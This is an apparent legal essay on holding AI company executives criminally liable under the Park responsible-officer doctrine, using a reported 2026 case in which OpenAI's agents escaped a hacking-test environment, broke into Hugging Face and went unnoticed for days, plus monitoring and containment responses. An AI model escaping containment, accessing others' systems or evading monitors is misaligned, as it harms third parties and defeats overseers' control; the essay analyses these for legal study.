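Internal deployment means running a model inside the company that built it, for research, testing or ordinary work. It used to be hard to say who approved this, because there was no launch to decide on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, now treats research, wider use by staff and public deployment as separate stages. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

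Letting staff use a model can be as important a step as releasing it. At that point the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. Because the review requires somebody to approve this step, prosecutors would have an authorizing officer to look for even if the company never released the model.

It is harder to identify the responsible executive at the research stage, because models in training take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. OpenAI's September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. If companies adopt such a rule, an executive will probably have to sign the documents.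 Until then, prosecutors would have to rely on the general authority of whoever runs research, and ultimately of the chief executive.

If a company offers a model only as an online service, its officers can restrict or withdraw it when something goes wrong, and they can be guilty if they fail to do so. They lose that power once the company releases the weights openly, because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

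Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in 2027 and its chief executive retires the next year. In 2029, a stranger uses the model to break into a hospital's network. If the crime is the break-in, the new chief executive was powerless to prevent it, and the old one can argue that they no longer held any position when it happened. Prosecutors would reply that the old chief executive could have refused to publish the weights, but it is unclear whether a court would extend *Park* to someone who had left before the crime. A legislature could avoid the problem by treating the release itself as the violation, so that the court would ask who had authority on the day of release.

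Customers often modify models, which makes the developer's role less clear. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that responsibility can fall on the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised an agent and the user who gave it a task. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. A civil court can divide damages among these parties, but a criminal court cannot find an officer partly guilty.

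Criminal liability could instead depend on whether the developer still had control. If a customer retrains a model on the developer's servers, the developer can inspect the result or cut off access, so its officers still have authority. If the customer downloads the weights and trains the safeguards away, the officers no longer have that authority. Prosecutors might argue that the officers should have expected this, since people are known to strip safeguards from open models. But accepting that argument would make publishing capable open weights a crime whenever somebody later misused them. A legislature that wants to restrict open weights could do it more directly by requiring a licence.

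### Can an officer always refuse?

Once prosecutors have shown authority, an officer can still raise the impossibility defence, which they must disprove beyond a reasonable doubt.

The argument for conviction is that an officer can always decline to release a model. Declining is also an ordinary precaution in this industry. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high. If a court accepted this argument, the defence would never succeed when a release led to harm. An officer who approved a model could be convicted even if every expert had thought it safe.

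If executives could never claim powerlessness because they can always withhold a release, food executives could never claim it either. Park could have closed the Baltimore warehouse, and any grocer can avoid selling contaminated food by selling no food. Chief Justice Burger nevertheless recognised the defence, so he must have thought that an officer could be powerless while the business stayed open. Prosecutors could answer that a model release is a single decision on a known date, whereas a grocery chain needs its warehouses every day. That difference is real and might persuade a court to expect more caution before a release, but it does not show that a company must stop releasing models altogether.

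The opposing argument is that some kinds of behaviour escape every test available before release. OpenAI treats the capabilities it finds in one round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may draw out more later. Its scale for loss-of-control risk includes models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, and a developer can hardly count on its tests to catch such a model. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI wants to build them for AI but acknowledges that matching the rigour of those industries is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

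If a court accepted the defence that no one could have found the problem, an officer whose company had run the best available tests would often be acquitted. Experts would disagree about whether anyone could have found it, and their disagreement might be enough for a reasonable doubt. Jurors would also find it harder to judge AI tests for themselves than to judge pest control in a food case.

Krook traces the worry to Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 about a "responsibility gap." Matthias argued that if a machine acts in ways its maker cannot foresee, society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. Krook's solution includes strict liability offences for AI developers, covering public harm and systemic risks. But a generous impossibility defence to such an offence would leave much of the gap open.

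OpenAI's candour about its tests could also weaken its officers' defence. The company has published that its tests find only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so its chief executive could not claim to be surprised that a model had abilities the tests missed.

Both arguments put too much weight on predicting what the model will do. Burger's test was whether the officer could have put preventive measures in place. A company can keep an unpredictable agent on a network without internet access, or release a new model to a few hundred customers first. The jury should therefore ask which measure would have stopped the violation and whether the officer could have ordered it. If no such measure existed short of abandoning the release, the jury should acquit the officer.

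Under this approach, an officer could not escape liability merely by showing that an AI agent acted on its own. California already has a similar rule, but only for civil cases. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes a recent state law that generally bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability solely on the ground that the system acted autonomously. The law does not by itself make anyone liable.

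The defence should also weaken over time, because each incident makes the next one easier to anticipate. When Alston & Bird's lawyers discuss an agent that hacks in a way nobody expected, they assume the model has no history of similar incidents. Ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change their analysis. They are writing about knowledge and intent under current hacking law, but the same facts would show that an officer had a chance to act.

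The defence would rarely apply if the crime were releasing a model without a required test, because the chief executive could wait for the results. Forged results might support the defence, although prosecutors would reply that the chief executive could have asked the laboratory to confirm them.

### The Hugging Face break-in under a hypothetical law

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally, agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. A statute could make it a crime for a developer's AI system to enter someone else's computers without authorization, and hold responsible officers liable as in *Park*. No such law exists, so nobody at OpenAI could be guilty under it, but the incident is a useful test case because the companies involved, investigators and California have disclosed so much about it.

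The company's violation would be easy to prove. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models compromised Hugging Face's systems, and it was running them for its own purposes. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which is a serious obstacle to prosecution under the existing hacking law but would not matter under strict liability.

Establishing who had authority would take more work. A researcher who designed the test could have changed it or called it off, but might have had no control over the surrounding network. The people in charge of research computing could have improved the containment. The chief executive presumably had power over all of them.

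OpenAI's later actions are good evidence of what its leaders could do. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. According to 日本時事新聞, it also cut frontier training off from the internet and built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Federal rules of evidence restrict the use of later repairs to prove fault, but they allow it to prove control, or to prove that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that, as an officer who claimed to have been powerless would.

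The officer's best evidence would be that the agents exploited software flaws nobody had known about, as Alston & Bird describe. The company could not have repaired those flaws beforehand. If better containment had been the only way to prevent the break-in, a jury might well have a reasonable doubt.

OpenAI could have watched its agents more closely during the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. By contrast, when an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's containment on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company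 stopped the job after two and a half hours.

OpenAI strengthened its controls after July, so the September response does not prove that it could have reacted as quickly before. But it is hard to see what would have made closer monitoring impossible. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, which is expensive at OpenAI's scale but still possible.

California also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If prosecutors proved this, the impossibility defence would probably fail for the chief executive and anyone else with authority over monitoring. It might still succeed for the researcher who designed the test. The executives would have a much better chance if the evidence showed that staff had watched the agents constantly and the agents had hidden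 their actions.

None of this would matter under a statute limited to release. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and running an internal test does not make a model available to outsiders. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* does state that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had "unleashed" one. But courts generally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

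Alston & Bird note that the test also included GPT-5.6 Sol, a model intended for more than internal research. That would not bring the break-in under a release statute either, because approving a model for customers is a different decision from testing its hacking skills with the usual safeguards removed.

### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit is civil and relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state wants an injunction, civil penalties and an order to end the danger.

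Bonta's account leaves little room for a responsibility gap. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those incidents happened before July, an officer could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the problem. No court has ruled on these allegations.

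The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No officer is named, although Bonta told reporters that "the people who create and operate these machines" must accept responsibility (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

Florida sued Altman personally in an earlier civil case about harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the state alleges Altman engaged in "reckless and willful conduct", which a prosecutor relying on *Park* would not have to prove.

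The California complaint also lists "Does 1-100" as defendants. Lawyers in the state use such placeholders for people or companies they may identify later, so California could still try to add an officer as a defendant.

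## Whether it is fair to punish an executive without proving fault

Even if a statute named the right officer, punished only a missed test and allowed the impossibility defence, courts would sometimes convict an executive who had done nothing most people would call wrong. Sepinwall (2014), who defends the Park doctrine, says in *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* that most scholars who write about it dislike it. Some think it is wrong in principle to punish a person who took no part in the crime. Others object that the doctrine gives prosecutors no principled way to tell the executives who deserve punishment from the many who do not.

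### Punishment and blame

A court publicly condemns someone when it convicts them of a crime. The philosopher Antony Duff treats punishment as a way for the state to communicate censure for wrongdoing. On that view, a court that convicts a blameless person makes a false accusation, even if the sentence is trivial.

Herbert Packer, an American law professor, wrote in 1962 that punishing people without regard to their state of mind is both "inefficacious and unjust." He thought it ineffective because the threat of punishment cannot deter people who do not know the facts that make their conduct criminal. *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus* (Hasnas, 2019) argues that extending officers' liability would probably even increase corporate crime. Packer thought it unjust because it stigmatises people who are not to blame, an objection that would hold even if strict liability deterred crime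 effectively.

The Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart emphasized choice more than blame. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he argued that the state should punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law, so that people can avoid punishment through their own choices. The Park doctrine is easier to justify under Hart's test than under Packer's, because an executive who never heard about the rats in a company warehouse may still have had a fair opportunity to keep them out. But Hart's test rules out convicting an executive who took every reasonable precaution and was unlucky.

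Courts have come close to punishing executives without proof of fault. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), a company officer told a janitor to clean up a contaminated food warehouse, and the janitor deliberately did not. The Ninth Circuit upheld the officer's conviction, reasoning that he should have checked sooner and foreseen that the janitor might fail. Petrin (2012), in *Circumscribing the "Prosecutor's Ticket to Tag the Elite"*, cites the case to show how little sympathy judges have for officers who delegate. The officer may have been slightly at fault, but many conscientious managers wait before checking that someone has carried out an order.

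An officer can also be liable when neither the officer nor the company was at fault. *The Trial of Joseph Dotterweich* describes his prosecution as strict liability for a strict liability offence, because the government never tried to prove that either the company or Dotterweich had been negligent. Suppose an AI company hires a respected laboratory to run a required test, and a software bug makes the laboratory report a test that never ran. The company has broken the law without being careless, and its chief executive might be guilty of the violation too.

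### What an officer takes on with the job

Chief Justice Burger argued in *Park* that nobody has to run a business whose products can hurt the public, and that the public may set demanding terms for people who choose to run one. An AI chief executive has great influence, is usually paid very well, and could do other work.

The argument that executives accept the risk of punishment when they take the job has some force, since we hold surgeons and pilots to stricter standards for similar reasons. But accepting a risk of punishment doesn't make the punishment deserved. If the law jailed one AI chief executive a year by lottery, everyone who took the job would have accepted the risk, and the jailing would still be unjust. Sepinwall herself lists consent among the "spurious" defences of the doctrine.

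It is also unclear what duties officers have accepted. Petrin points out that American company law requires much less of them than *Park* does. In Delaware, shareholders who accuse directors of failing to make the company obey the law must show that the directors consciously neglected their duties, and directors may rely on reports from subordinates. An executive could therefore satisfy every duty owed to shareholders and still be guilty of a crime for the same conduct. That is not unfair in itself, because shareholders can accept risks for themselves but not for the public. But it means a legislature should state the stricter duty plainly before anyone claims that officers accepted it.

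Burger's argument works better if it rests on a duty to prevent violations that comes with the job, rather than on consent. An officer who fails in that duty has then done something wrong. The difficulty is that blame depends on what the duty requires. If officers must take good care, failing is blameworthy, but the prosecutor or the court then has to consider how much care the officer took. If officers must guarantee the result, they can fail without being to blame.

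Sepinwall argues that personal guilt is unnecessary for punishment. When a company does well, its chief executive is rewarded even if they had little to do with it. If a research team finds a better way to train models while the chief executive is on holiday, the chief executive's shares still go up. Sepinwall argues that the executive's role in the company justifies both this reward and punishment for the company's crimes. She criticises other defenders for treating the doctrine as a form of negligence, because that gives up what makes it powerful.

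Her analogy helps explain why people are angry when executives keep their bonuses after a disaster, but I doubt it justifies a conviction, because an undeserved conviction wrongs the executive and an undeserved bonus does not. The natural remedy for an undeserved gain is to make the executive give it back, and American law already has a rule of this kind. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and chief financial officers must repay some of their pay if misconduct forces the company to restate its accounts. In *SEC v. Jenkins* (2010), a federal court in Arizona held that this rule applies even if the chief executive was not personally involved in the misconduct. More than $4 million was at stake, according to Petrin. A similar rule could make AI executives repay what they earned from an unlawful release without convicting them of a crime.

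Justice Frankfurter gave another reason in *Dotterweich*, writing that the law puts the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger" because consumers cannot protect themselves. Petrin replies that this borrows from accident law, where one of two innocent people has to bear a loss. Accident law usually makes the company pay, partly because it profits from the activity and can spread the cost. An officer does not directly collect the profits and cannot spread the cost. The point about profits is weaker for AI founders who own large stakes in their companies. But the accident-law argument still does not support jailing founders, because jail does not shift the loss from the victims to anyone.

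### One person answering for many

Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, and critics think punishing one of them when something goes wrong is scapegoating. Sepinwall cites the law professor Albert Alschuler, who compared the doctrine to frankpledge, under which the authorities could punish innocent members of a group for what one member had done.

The usual reply is that one person can have the authority to prevent a failure that many people caused. Suppose a company skips a required bioweapons test because one team thought another had run it, the schedule slipped, and the person who would have noticed was on leave. Everyone involved can honestly say that the failure was mostly somebody else's. But the chief executive could have refused to approve the release until someone produced the results. An ordinary member of a frankpledge group may have had no such power over a neighbour.

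This reply is convincing where a company has set rules for who approves a release, as OpenAI has, but less so for models still in training.

Officer liability might reduce scapegoating. If only people who personally did something wrong can be guilty, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident, as it did on the backup driver in the Tempe self-driving case. When Sepinwall wrote about the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed eleven people, the government had charged only four individuals. Two were supervisors on the rig. Prosecutors accused the other two, an engineer and a regional vice-president, of obstruction rather than causing the spill. Sepinwall noted that none of the four was a high-level BP official.

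Still, the doctrine can produce scapegoats. In *State v. Kailua Auto Wreckers* (1980), a Hawaii court held a woman personally liable for an environmental offence. According to Petrin, she took no active part in the business and never set company policy. Sepinwall considers cases against "officers in name only" misuses of the doctrine. Her guidelines would limit it to executives we would think it right to credit when the company does well. An AI statute could avoid the problem by basing liability on the power to stop the release, not on job title.

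Convicting an individual but not the company, as happened in Dotterweich's case, also looks like scapegoating. Petrin calls such outcomes "utterly absurd," because the officer is supposed to be answering for the company's offence. Dotterweich's jury deadlocked on the charge against the company rather than acquitting it, but the result is still hard to defend. Legislators could require the jury to find that the company broke the law before considering the officer's guilt.

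### Who decides whom to charge

Several people in a company may have had enough authority to be guilty, so prosecutors have a great deal of choice about whom to charge. In the newspaper column that gave Petrin's article its title, a columnist writing about the BP spill thought the doctrine might let prosecutors "tag BP's hierarchical elite" and ease a political problem for the government.

Petrin mainly criticizes judges, who he thinks have held officers to duties that the legislature gave only to companies. In one case, an appeals court found it "self-evident" that the president of an x-ray company was personally a "manufacturer" of x-ray machines. The Supreme Court showed more restraint in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), where it declined to hold a real-estate company's president liable for an employee's housing discrimination. It described the rule in *Dotterweich* and *Park* as "unusually strict"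 and looked for a clear sign that Congress wanted that rule. An AI statute that expressly covered officers would answer Petrin's objection about judges, but it would leave prosecutors with just as much discretion.

Prosecutors' discretion over whom to charge could be dangerous in AI, because the leaders of the big companies have political friends and enemies. Any large company will eventually miss a filing deadline. An administration could ignore late reports from five companies and charge the chief executive of a sixth, who had criticised the president. The charge would be accurate, and under strict liability an honest mistake would be no defence. American courts will dismiss a case as selective prosecution only on strong evidence of an improper motive, which defendants rarely have.

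The standard reply is that agencies can publish criteria for bringing charges, as the FDA has done since 2011. Under the FDA's manual, staff who want a *Park* case must also consult the centre responsible for the product and explain to the agency's criminal investigators why it would be beneficial. In some cases the agency first sends the suspect a notice and considers the response.

But the criteria do not bind the agency, and the manual repeats the Supreme Court's view that it would be "futile" to try to define who may have a responsible relationship to a violation.

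Internal criteria help restrain a careless or overzealous official, because somebody else has to approve the case. They restrain an agency's own leaders much less, because those leaders can rewrite the manual. Criteria written into the statute would be stronger. Congress could, for example, bar prosecutors from charging an officer over a late report unless the regulator had sent a written warning and given the company 30 days to comply. However, an officer could then ignore reporting deadlines until a warning arrived.

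### When an executive can know what the law requires

It is unfair to punish people who could not have found out what the law required. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed a woman's conviction for failing to register as a felon in Los Angeles, because nothing would have alerted her to the duty. An AI chief executive could hardly make that argument, since frontier companies employ lawyers to follow new legislation and lobbyists to influence it.

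Strict liability is harder to justify when the executive could not know what would satisfy the law. If the law lists the tests that a company must run before release, a lawyer can compare the list with the results and advise the executive whether to sign. But suppose it is a crime to release a model that later causes a catastrophe. An executive approves a model in March after it passes every known safety test. In May, researchers publish a new technique for getting past safeguards, and in June somebody uses it to kill people. No lawyer could have warned the executive in March that signing would turn out to be a crime. Hart's objection applies in full, because the executive could have been sure of obeying the law only by releasing nothing.

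Many cases would fall between those two. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) discusses a similar problem with the duties managers owe their companies. If an AI harm was hard to foresee, it is harder to show that managers breached those duties by failing to prevent it. But once a harm has led to successful lawsuits, managers are on notice. Petrin gives the example of a jury that found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The Harvard law professor John Coates then asked what the companies' boards would do with that fact.

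Petrin writes about civil liability, but his point about notice seems sound for criminal law too. An executive who approves a hacking test in 2027 will know that agents can escape, because it happened in 2026. But the executive still needs to know how much protection the law requires, such as complete disconnection from the internet or only constant monitoring.

American courts seem to recognise this difference in civil cases. According to Petrin, they have declined to hold developers strictly liable merely for releasing systems known to make mistakes, and have considered the developers' warnings and their care to reduce errors. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a case about allegedly defamatory statements by ChatGPT. It would be odd to convict an executive when the company would not even have to pay damages.

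The objection is weak if the crime is skipping a step on a list, though it is strong if the crime depends on later harm. A list can still be unfair if it changes often. If a regulator adds a test on Monday and a company releases a model on Wednesday, the executive has had little chance to comply. The law could avoid this by judging each release against the list in force a month earlier, with an exception for emergencies.

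### Canada's limit on prison

Canadian courts have turned some of these objections into constitutional law. In *R v Sault Ste-Marie* (1978), the city had hired Cherokee Disposal to get rid of its rubbish. Waste from the disposal site seeped into a stream 20 feet away, and the city was charged with pollution. The Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether prosecutors needed to prove a guilty mind and, if not, whether the city had any defence.

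Justice Brian Dickson, writing for a unanimous court, divided offences into three categories. Riverview Legal's *Strict Liability, Absolute Liability, Mens Rea* reproduces part of his reasoning. Canadian lawyers use "strict liability" for offences that allow a due-diligence defence, which succeeds if the accused proves they took all reasonable care. They use "absolute liability" for offences without that defence. That term is closer to what American lawyers mean by "strict liability."

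| Canadian category | What the prosecutor must prove | Due-diligence defence | Can it carry prison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True crime | The act and a guilty mind | Not needed | Yes |
| Strict liability | The act | Yes, if the accused proves it | Yes |
| Absolute liability | The act | No | No |

Dickson placed the pollution charge in the middle category, so the city could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken all reasonable steps. Public-welfare offences now normally fall into that category. Canadian courts treat such an offence as one of absolute liability only if the legislature clearly says so, according to the legal text *Absolute Liability Offences*.

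The ban on prison came later, after Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms. British Columbia had made it a crime to drive while banned or suspended, with a minimum of seven days in jail, whether or not the driver knew of the ban. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Reference Re Section 94(2) of the Motor Vehicle Act (B.C.)* (1985) that this violated the Charter. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Section 94 BC Vehicle Act Reference* quotes the central objection, that under such a law a court could convict someone who "has not really done anything wrong." The court thought a government could justify such a law only in exceptional conditions, such as a war or an epidemic.

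Absolute liability is lawful in Canada if nobody can go to jail for it. In *R. v. Pontes (P.)* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the offence of driving under a ban that took effect automatically, without notice to the driver. The lack of notice made a due-diligence defence unavailable, but the Court upheld the offence because another provincial statute ruled out prison for absolute liability.

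A Canadian copy of the Park doctrine would probably be unconstitutional if it allowed prison sentences, because an officer could be jailed despite taking all reasonable care, if they fell short of the extraordinary care that the impossibility defence requires. Canada's defence of reasonable care is broader, but defendants must prove it on the balance of probabilities, whereas American prosecutors must disprove a claim of powerlessness.

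The United States has no equivalent national rule. Packer summed up the Supreme Court's cases by writing that mens rea is an important requirement but not a constitutional one, "except sometimes." The Eighth Circuit upheld the DeCosters' three-month sentences against a due-process challenge, but one of the judges who voted to uphold them thought the DeCosters had been negligent.

Some American authorities have come close to the Canadian position. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), an influential template for state criminal law, would reduce strict liability offences to "violations," which carry fines but not jail. In *Commonwealth v. Koczwara* (1959), Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a $500 fine for a tavern owner whose staff had sold beer to minors while he was away, but struck down his three-month jail sentence. A state that wanted to jail AI executives without proof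 of fault would therefore have to consider its own constitution as well as the federal one.

### Liability for the company alone

A legislature could avoid most of these objections by punishing only companies. Petrin suggested in May 2026 that AI might eventually push the law in that direction.

A company's wrong becomes harder to trace to a human employee as AI systems act in ways that nobody chose or expected. Petrin would therefore give companies their own duty to use AI safely, and judge the organisation as a whole against an objective standard of care. A few American courts have already moved in this direction by combining what several employees knew into a single corporate state of mind. Petrin does not favour strict liability for all AI harms, even for companies, because the risks vary so much between uses.

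In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, a summary published in June, Petrin expects managers to become stewards as AI takes over more of a company's decisions. Their job would be to set up good systems and controls, and their personal fault would matter little. He predicts that in the long run the law will judge any remaining human managers solely by the systems and safeguards they put in place.

Petrin is forecasting the distant future, and he acknowledges that current law still requires human judgment. In a 2026 case he discusses, the Federal Court of Australia commented that directors may use AI to understand their board papers, but that it "cannot displace judgment." His papers concern civil claims and managers' duties to their companies, so applying them to criminal law is an inference. He was also arguing in 2012 that liability belonged mainly with companies, so the future he predicts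 is close to the one he already preferred.

Judging a steward by the company's safeguards also resembles *Park*, in which Burger judged John Park by whether he had put measures in place to keep rats out of the warehouses. The remaining disputes are whether a reasonable set of safeguards is enough to protect the officer, and whether an officer who falls short should be convicted of a crime or only sued.

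For now, a person decides whether to release a frontier model, often under a document that identifies the decision-maker. If a company handed that decision to an AI system, a prosecutor could reasonably ask which person chose to delegate it.

### Light penalties and terrible harms

People have tolerated public-welfare offences largely because defendants had so little to lose. Wrongly blaming an executive for a rat infestation and fining them $250 is a minor injustice, but the same mistake would be intolerable if it led to a ten-year sentence.

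Penalties for responsible officers had grown well before anyone proposed them for AI. Petrin mentions one officer who received three years in prison and a $500,000 fine for an environmental crime, and reports that BP officials could have faced up to 15 years. Legislators would want sentences to match the harms people fear from AI, such as engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids.

*Staples*, the machine-gun case, is the best guide to how American courts would respond. The Court left the ten-year maximum sentence in place but required prosecutors to prove knowledge, partly because the sentence was so long. Justice Thomas noted that the older cases might suggest a felony is incompatible with the theory behind public-welfare offences, though he did not go that far.

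The Court reasoned similarly in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which concerned doctors accused of prescribing opioids improperly. The rule on proper prescribing was vague and the penalties were severe, and the Court held that prosecutors must prove the doctors knew or intended that their prescriptions were unauthorized. An AI executive facing 20 years in prison for releasing an "unsafe" model could use much the same argument to require proof of a guilty mind, even if the statute did not mention one.

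Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that no guilty mind is required. But the constitutional doubts about imprisoning people without proof of fault would remain, and they would be stronger for longer prison sentences.

A higher maximum sentence would also make strict liability more unfair. Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, has suggested treating strict liability as a problem of proportion, because the careful and the reckless can receive the same punishment. A judge can try to separate them at sentencing, as Judge Bennett did with the DeCosters, but on a lower standard of proof than a conviction requires. The judge's findings matter little when the maximum is one year, but they could account for nearly all of the punishment when it is 20. Sepinwall, who does not think personal guilt is needed for a conviction, still wants the sentence to match the blame the executive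 deserves.

A legislature could keep the penalty light, for example by making it a misdemeanour to release a model without a required test. A light penalty would be easier to defend, but only until a model released without the required test helped to kill several hundred people. Prosecutors might then try to get around the one-year maximum for a misdemeanour, such as by charging a separate count for each missing test, as John Park faced five counts over one warehouse, and asking for consecutive sentences. Legislators could prevent this by capping the total sentence, but they would be under great pressure to raise the cap after the first disaster.

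## What personal liability adds to company liability

The main practical argument for prosecuting executives is deterrence. But a company that has to pay for the harm its models do already has a reason to be careful, and it can use pay, promotion and dismissal to give its staff a reason too. Personal liability is justified, despite its unfairness, only if it prevents harm that company liability would not.

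### Making the company pay

A developer that releases a powerful model gets the profit, while other people bear much of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and their textbook remedy is to make whoever causes the cost pay for it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) argues for doing this through strict tort liability, under which developers would pay damages even if they had been careful. Courts would then not have to define reasonable care in a highly technical field. Developers would also have a reason to look for new precautions, whereas negligence law requires only well-established ones, a weak demand when nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

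Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. He therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages in near misses, where a system did modest harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion, so each victim would also receive $20 million in punitive damages.

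The $2 billion award would make the developer pay for the full risk only if every such deployment led to an award. If one in twenty did, the award would have to be $40 billion. Weil acknowledges that courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award large multiples of the actual harm. He also says the scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable, in civil law, if an AI model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A victim could collect full damages from any developer whose work contributed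 to the model. A company that released a model's weights would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the liable parties as companies. But the bill's definition of a developer includes any person who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over training or release. It exempts board members without that authority and passive investors. A chief executive who personally runs releases is arguably covered and could owe damages without being at fault.

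The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, without a law requiring it, judges who think AI benefits society will probably not hold its developers strictly liable. The most obvious basis for strict liability would be the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that courts hesitate to add activities to the list and usually stop applying the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, wants courts to apply the rule to AI anyway, but admits that they have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, which a data breach may not involve.

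For now, most victims would probably have to prove the company was negligent. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

### Harm larger than the company

Even perfect strict liability cannot make people weigh losses larger than their assets, as *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows formally. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose.

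Suppose a company spends x on precautions, which leave a chance p(x) of an accident causing harm h. The best level of spending for society minimises x + p(x)h. If the company's assets y are smaller than h and it cares only about its expected costs, it will minimise x + p(x)y. It then gains too little from each reduction in risk, so it spends too little on safety. It may also enter a business it should have stayed out of.

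This problem is smaller under negligence liability because a company that takes the required care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability precautions only reduce the chance that it will have to pay. Negligence liability can therefore make care worthwhile even for a company that could not pay the full damages.

Shavell considered several remedies. Compulsory insurance works if the insurer can observe the company's precautions and set the premium accordingly. If it cannot, an insured company may take less care than an uninsured one. Regulators can require precautions directly, but only those they know are needed. Criminal penalties, especially prison, can influence people who are not worried enough about losing their assets, but they are costly to impose.

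### Executives whom the company cannot control

A company may also be unable to make its staff as careful as its owners would like. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which an employee can cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care. Taking care would cost the employee $2,000 and prevent $15,000 of expected harm. But the worst the company can do after an accident is withhold the employee's wage of about $32,000. Reducing the chance of losing that wage by three percentage points is worth only about $970 to the employee, which is less than the $2,000 cost, so the employee doesn't take care.

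If the state can also fine the employee $100,000 after an accident, being careful becomes worth about $4,000 to the employee, who is then careful. The company has to pay higher wages to compensate for the risk of a fine, but fewer accidents bring its total costs down from $50,000 to $38,000 per unit of output, so in this model the company wants the state to punish its employees.

Polinsky and Shavell nevertheless concluded that only companies should be strictly liable, and that the state should punish employees for negligence. In their example, taking care reduces the chance of the $100,000 fine from 4% to 1% under a strict rule, saving $3,000 in expected fines, but reduces it to zero under a negligence rule, saving $4,000. A negligence rule also lets the state threaten prison without imprisoning careful people. Both advantages depend on courts being able to tell who was careful.

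This result is awkward for supporters of the Park doctrine, who often rely on deterrence. But a strict offence of releasing a model without a required test has much of the same advantage, because an officer who makes sure the company runs the test avoids liability. The law sets the standard of care in advance, and a court only has to check whether the company met it.

Polinsky and Shavell doubted that even top officers would have a net worth of several million dollars, except perhaps in very large companies. Some AI founders are worth billions, so their companies could in principle penalise them heavily, but a board may be unable to discipline a founder who controls the votes.

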